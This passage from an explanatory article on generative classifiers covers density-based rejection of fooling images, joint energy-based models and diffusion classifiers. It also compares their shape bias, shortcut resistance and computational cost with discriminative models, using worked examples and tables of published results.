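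$$\tilde p(x\mid y)=\lambda\,p(x\mid y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{other}}(x)$$

The added term is the same for every class, so the ranking of the classes doesn't change. But if $\lambda$ is small, nearly all the images the model generates come from the unrelated distribution. In practice, one diffusion model could already classify faces with 90% accuracy while the faces it generated still had obvious flaws.

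The protection Nguyen and colleagues envisioned comes from rejecting images with a low $p(x)$. At $x=10$ both densities are tiny, so a threshold on $p(x)$ would reject the input even though the label looks certain.

### High densities for the wrong images

Rejection works well in one dimension, but densities are less intuitive when an image has thousands of values. Suppose each image in a dataset has 3,072 values, the same number as a CIFAR-10 photograph, and each value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density of an image is a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is close to 3,072 for a typical image and 0 for a plain grey image whose values are all zero. The grey image's density is therefore about $10^{667}$ times that of a typical image, although the dataset would practically never contain such an image.

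Typical images dominate the dataset because there are so many more of them, not because any single one is especially probable. A second dataset with half the contrast would also score about 1,152 higher in log-density than the first, so a threshold that rejects only low densities would accept all of it.

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported such a failure in deep generative models, which gave higher likelihoods to images from another dataset than to images from their training set. One possible explanation is that images with less contrast or detail can lie near the centre of a distribution, where the density is highest. This could make it harder to detect fooling images, some of which are almost entirely black or white.

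One fix is to reject images with unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. In the example, nearly all genuine images have a sum of squares within 235 of 3,072, so this test would reject both the grey image and the low-contrast dataset. But the test checks only density, so it would accept an image with a single value of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else, which has a typical density but looks nothing like the genuine images.

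Another fix is to divide $p(x)$ by the density under a second model that represents images in general. Smoothness, for example, might raise both densities, so its effect would cancel out. However, the result is a ratio, like $p(y\mid x)$, so it can be high even where both densities are tiny.

### From digits to photographs

Early work on classifying images with generative models used simple images. In 2018, Schott and colleagues applied *analysis by synthesis* to MNIST, where a classifier reconstructs the image under each possible label and picks the label that explains it best. Fetaya and colleagues reported in 2020 that such classifiers had limits on harder images.

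Bayes' rule suggests a reason. With $K$ equally common classes,

$$\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log K\le\log K$$

Knowing the label can therefore raise an image's log-density by at most 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The log-density combines contributions from thousands of pixel values, so a model can describe images well overall and still classify them badly. If a model's estimate of each of 3,072 contributions is off by 0.001 in favour of the wrong class, the total error is 3.1, more than the label can contribute with ten classes.

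### Joint energy-based models

A joint energy-based model (JEM) gets both $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(x)$ from the logits of an ordinary classifier. Will Grathwohl and colleagues introduced the method, and Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, set out its mathematics. It treats the exponential of each logit as an unnormalised joint probability, the same reading that Srinivas and Fleuret used to explain recognisable gradients. Adding these up over the classes gives

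$$\log p(x)=\log\sum_c\exp(l_c(x))-\log Z$$

Unlike the softmax probabilities, this sum depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same class probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0, but they imply a density about 22,000 times as high. Ordinary training does not constrain this level, and a JEM uses it to represent how probable the image is.

The constant $Z$ involves every possible image, so nobody can compute it exactly. Training avoids this by comparing real images with synthetic ones:

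1. Take a stored synthetic image and change its pixels for about 20 steps to raise the implied density, adding a little random noise each time.
2. Adjust the network's weights to raise the implied density of real photographs and lower that of the synthetic image.
3. Train the class probabilities on the labels as usual.

This resembles retraining a classifier on fooling images, except that the process makes new counterexamples throughout training and doesn't put them in a separate class.

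According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), researchers have reported that joint training improves calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), the detection of unfamiliar inputs and resistance to adversarial changes. These results support the 2015 prediction. However, *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) notes reports of unstable training, and *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) adds that JEMs generate worse images than dedicated generators.

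Some successors reduce the computation needed for sampling or replace sampling with an adversarially trained generator. Another, the Energy-based Classifier and Generator (EGC), combines the idea with diffusion by training one network to classify and generate images at many noise levels.

### Classifying with a diffusion model

Diffusion models made it practical to use generative classifiers on ordinary photographs. In 2023, Alexander Li and colleagues, and separately Kevin Clark and Priyank Jaini, showed how to turn an existing diffusion model into a classifier. *BiGain* (2026) describes the procedure:

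1. Choose several noise levels and draw a random noise image for each, using the same set for every label.
2. Add the noise to the photograph.
3. For each label, ask the diffusion model to predict the noise, given the noisy photograph and that label.
4. Compute the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, and average it over the set.
5. Pick the label with the lowest average error.

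The error can stand in for $-\log p(x\mid y)$ because diffusion models train on a reweighted bound on this quantity. A label that describes the photograph correctly should help the model separate the noise from the image.

The two normally distributed classes show what the error measures. At a noise level of $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the best possible denoiser for a class with mean $m$ and variance 1 has an expected squared error of

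$$0.25+0.25\,(x-m)^2$$

| $x$ | Error with the label "positive" | Error with the label "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 30.5 |

For genuine members of the positive class, the average error with the correct label is 0.5. At $x=10$ the error is far above that with either label, yet the classifier still chooses "positive", by a margin ten times as large as at $x=1$. A system that also checked the size of the lower error could reject the input.

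The plain grey image from the example with 3,072 values would still pass that check, because its denoising error is 0.25 per value, half the average for genuine images. A threshold on denoising error can therefore have the same weakness as a threshold on density.

### Shape bias and blurred images

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three text-to-image models as classifiers on 17 collections of altered images, including the cats with elephant skin. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. The third, Parti, generates an image as a sequence of tokens and can compute $p(x\mid y)$ in a single run per label. For each class, they used the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name.

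All three models chose the shape over the texture about as often as people did. Jaini and colleagues noticed that the images the diffusion models reconstructed during classification usually lacked texture, and suggested that denoising might favour coarse structure.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, proposed a simpler explanation for Imagen's results. Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes much of the fine texture. They shrank or blurred images in the same way for OpenCLIP, a discriminative model, without retraining it. The table combines results from both studies.

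| Viewer | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative model | 87% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 96% | 72% |

Blurring alone gave OpenCLIP the same shape bias as people, so a high shape bias isn't evidence that a classifier is generative. Shape bias also depends on the prompts. Jaini and colleagues found that CLIP's shape bias rose from 57% with 80 prompts per class to 80% with the single prompt they used for the generative models, although its accuracy was then much lower.

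Shrinking the images doesn't fully explain the shape bias. Stable Diffusion received images at 512 by 512 pixels and Parti at 256 by 256, and both still had a strong shape bias. These models also differ from ordinary classifiers in size, architecture and training images, any of which could be responsible for the bias.

Chang Ortega and colleagues controlled for these differences using JEMs. They trained eleven networks with the same architecture and data, varying only the weight $\alpha$ of the generative objective from 0 (labels only) to 1 (images only). Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$ and reached almost 70% in the best mixed networks. They also changed the conflicting images to raise their density under each network. This increased shape bias further when $\alpha$ was at least 0.3 but had almost no effect when $\alpha$ was 0.

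This is the best evidence that learning $p(x)$ itself makes a network rely more on shape. But across six comparisons with people, including which parts of a photograph mattered for recognition, the closest matches all came from mixed objectives, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.8, rather than from a purely generative one.

All three generative classifiers were much worse than people at recognising rotated images, and they also had trouble generating rotated objects. Imagen did badly on images stripped of their coarse structure.

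### Avoiding shortcuts

Unlike a classifier trained on labels, a model of $p(x\mid y)$ can't stop at one convenient cue, because it has to account for the whole image. Li and colleagues tested whether this helps on five datasets in which a cue that works during training becomes unreliable:

- *Waterbirds* shows water birds and land birds, usually against matching backgrounds.
- *CelebA* asks whether a person is blond, and its training photographs include few blond men.
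- *Camelyon17* contains tissue slides from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing.
- *FMoW* contains satellite images and tests classifiers on a later period and on different regions.
- *CivilComments* asks whether an online comment is toxic, and the mention of particular groups can mislead a classifier.

They trained diffusion models for the images and a language model for the comments. The table compares these models with ordinary training and with the best of four discriminative methods, one of which is ordinary training. The "hard test" is accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon17 and on the worst-performing group for the other datasets. All figures are percentages.

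| Dataset | Usual test, ordinary | Usual test, generative | Hard test, ordinary | Hard test, best discriminative | Hard test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

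The generative classifiers did best on every hard test, though on CelebA they beat the best alternative by only half a point. On the usual tests, discriminative training was slightly better on CelebA and much better on CivilComments.

Li and colleagues looked for other explanations for the gap. The diffusion models had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 only 26 million, but larger ResNets did not close the gap. The diffusion models also used images compressed by an encoder that had been trained on additional data. When a simple encoder fitted to each dataset replaced it, accuracy on the hard Waterbirds test fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, while the result for Camelyon17 improved. The pretrained encoder contributed to the largest gain, but without it the generative classifier still did far better on Waterbirds.

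How a model learns the joint probability also matters. On CivilComments, the researchers trained the same kind of language model with the label before or after the text. With the label first, the model learned $p(x\mid y)$ and scored 61.4% on the worst group. With the label last, it learned $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ and scored only 35.4%, about the same as a model that learned $p(y\mid x)$ alone. Both orders describe the same joint probability, so perfect models would make identical predictions. But adding $p(x)$ did not stop the label-last model from relying on shortcuts. This differs from the JEM result, perhaps because a JEM computes both probabilities from the same logits.

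### When discriminative models do better

Li and colleagues compared two simple linear classifiers on artificial data to find out when generative classifiers have an advantage. Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$. A *core* feature has the label as its mean and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A *shortcut* feature equals $B$ times the label in 90% of cases and $-B$ times the label in the rest. About a thousand other features contain only noise.

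The discriminative classifier was logistic regression, and the generative one was linear discriminant analysis. Linear discriminant analysis fits a normal distribution to each class, with the same variances and correlations for both. When features are independent within each class, it weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance.

With unlimited data and $B=1$, this gives the core feature a weight of 88.9 and the shortcut 4.4 when $\sigma=0.15$. When $\sigma=0.6$, the core feature's weight falls to 5.6, so the shortcut becomes almost as important. Generative classifiers of this kind give more weight to features that vary little within a class, which aren't always the ones people consider essential.

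The experimental results were consistent with this. With $\sigma=0.15$, the generative classifier barely used the shortcut after only 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it heavily until it had been trained on thousands. With $\sigma=0.6$, logistic regression did better both on ordinary data and on cases where the shortcut was wrong. It also tended to do better when the other features contained little noise, since it had less noise to overfit.

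### Backgrounds and large objects

The results on Waterbirds suggest that generative classifiers can avoid relying on backgrounds, but Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, found the opposite with Stable Diffusion 2. On photographs from 20 classes with altered backgrounds, its accuracy fell much more than that of an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder. The diffusion classifier was also more easily misled by large objects, often failing to detect that a caption named the wrong small object.

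The method may contribute to this because it averages the denoising error over the whole image. Suppose an animal covers 10% of a picture. If the correct label lowers the error by 0.05 per pixel on the animal but raises it by 0.01 per pixel elsewhere, the average error rises by 0.004 and the classifier rejects the correct label. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a remedy that gives more weight to errors on the object. It also describes how diffusion classifiers tend to do better on concepts that are common in their training data.

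The different training tasks might explain the conflict with the Waterbirds results. Li and colleagues trained their model from scratch with bird types as labels, whereas Stable Diffusion learned from captions, which can describe a whole scene.

Diffusion classifiers did better at linking properties to objects. Shown a strawberry and a banana, a model might match the picture with "a yellow strawberry" because the picture contains yellow. With fruit in natural colours, OpenCLIP made this kind of mistake 87% of the time and the diffusion classifier 64%. Fathi and colleagues report less of this bias in all the other categories, but less bias didn't always mean more correct answers. For materials and textures, the diffusion classifier was right only 7.9% of the time with two objects present, compared with 25.9% for OpenCLIP.

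### The cost of classification and of a fooling test

An ordinary classifier runs once per image, however many labels it has, while a diffusion classifier runs once for every combination of label and noise sample. For the datasets with two labels, Li and colleagues used 100 noise samples per label, which took 200 runs per image. With 1,000 labels and 50 samples per label, each image would need 50,000 runs.

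Pruning reduces the computation by testing all the labels briefly and then concentrating on the most promising ones. For FMoW, Li and colleagues used 100 samples per label and another 400 for each of the best five. They still call the computation needed to use these classifiers "impractically high". Training is less of a problem, since each of their diffusion models took about three days on one graphics processor. A JEM, by contrast, takes a lot of computation to train but classifies an image in one run.

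Jaini, Li, Fathi and their respective colleagues measured diffusion classifiers' mistakes on fixed collections of images. They did not search for unrecognisable images that the classifiers would label with confidence, so their results don't directly test the 2015 prediction. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which generative classifiers resisted adversarial changes better, but the altered images in those studies stay close to real photographs.

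The amount of computation would also make a direct test difficult. SPOOF, the dot-by-dot search by Gupta, Adami and Dolson, tested 50,000 images for each ImageNet class. A diffusion classifier with 1,000 labels and 50 noise samples would need 50,000 runs to test each image, so a single fooling image would require 2.5 billion runs. Pruning or using gradients could reduce this considerably. To test the idea of rejecting improbable images, the search would have to look for a typical density as well as a confident label, because an image can have a typical density without looking like a photograph.
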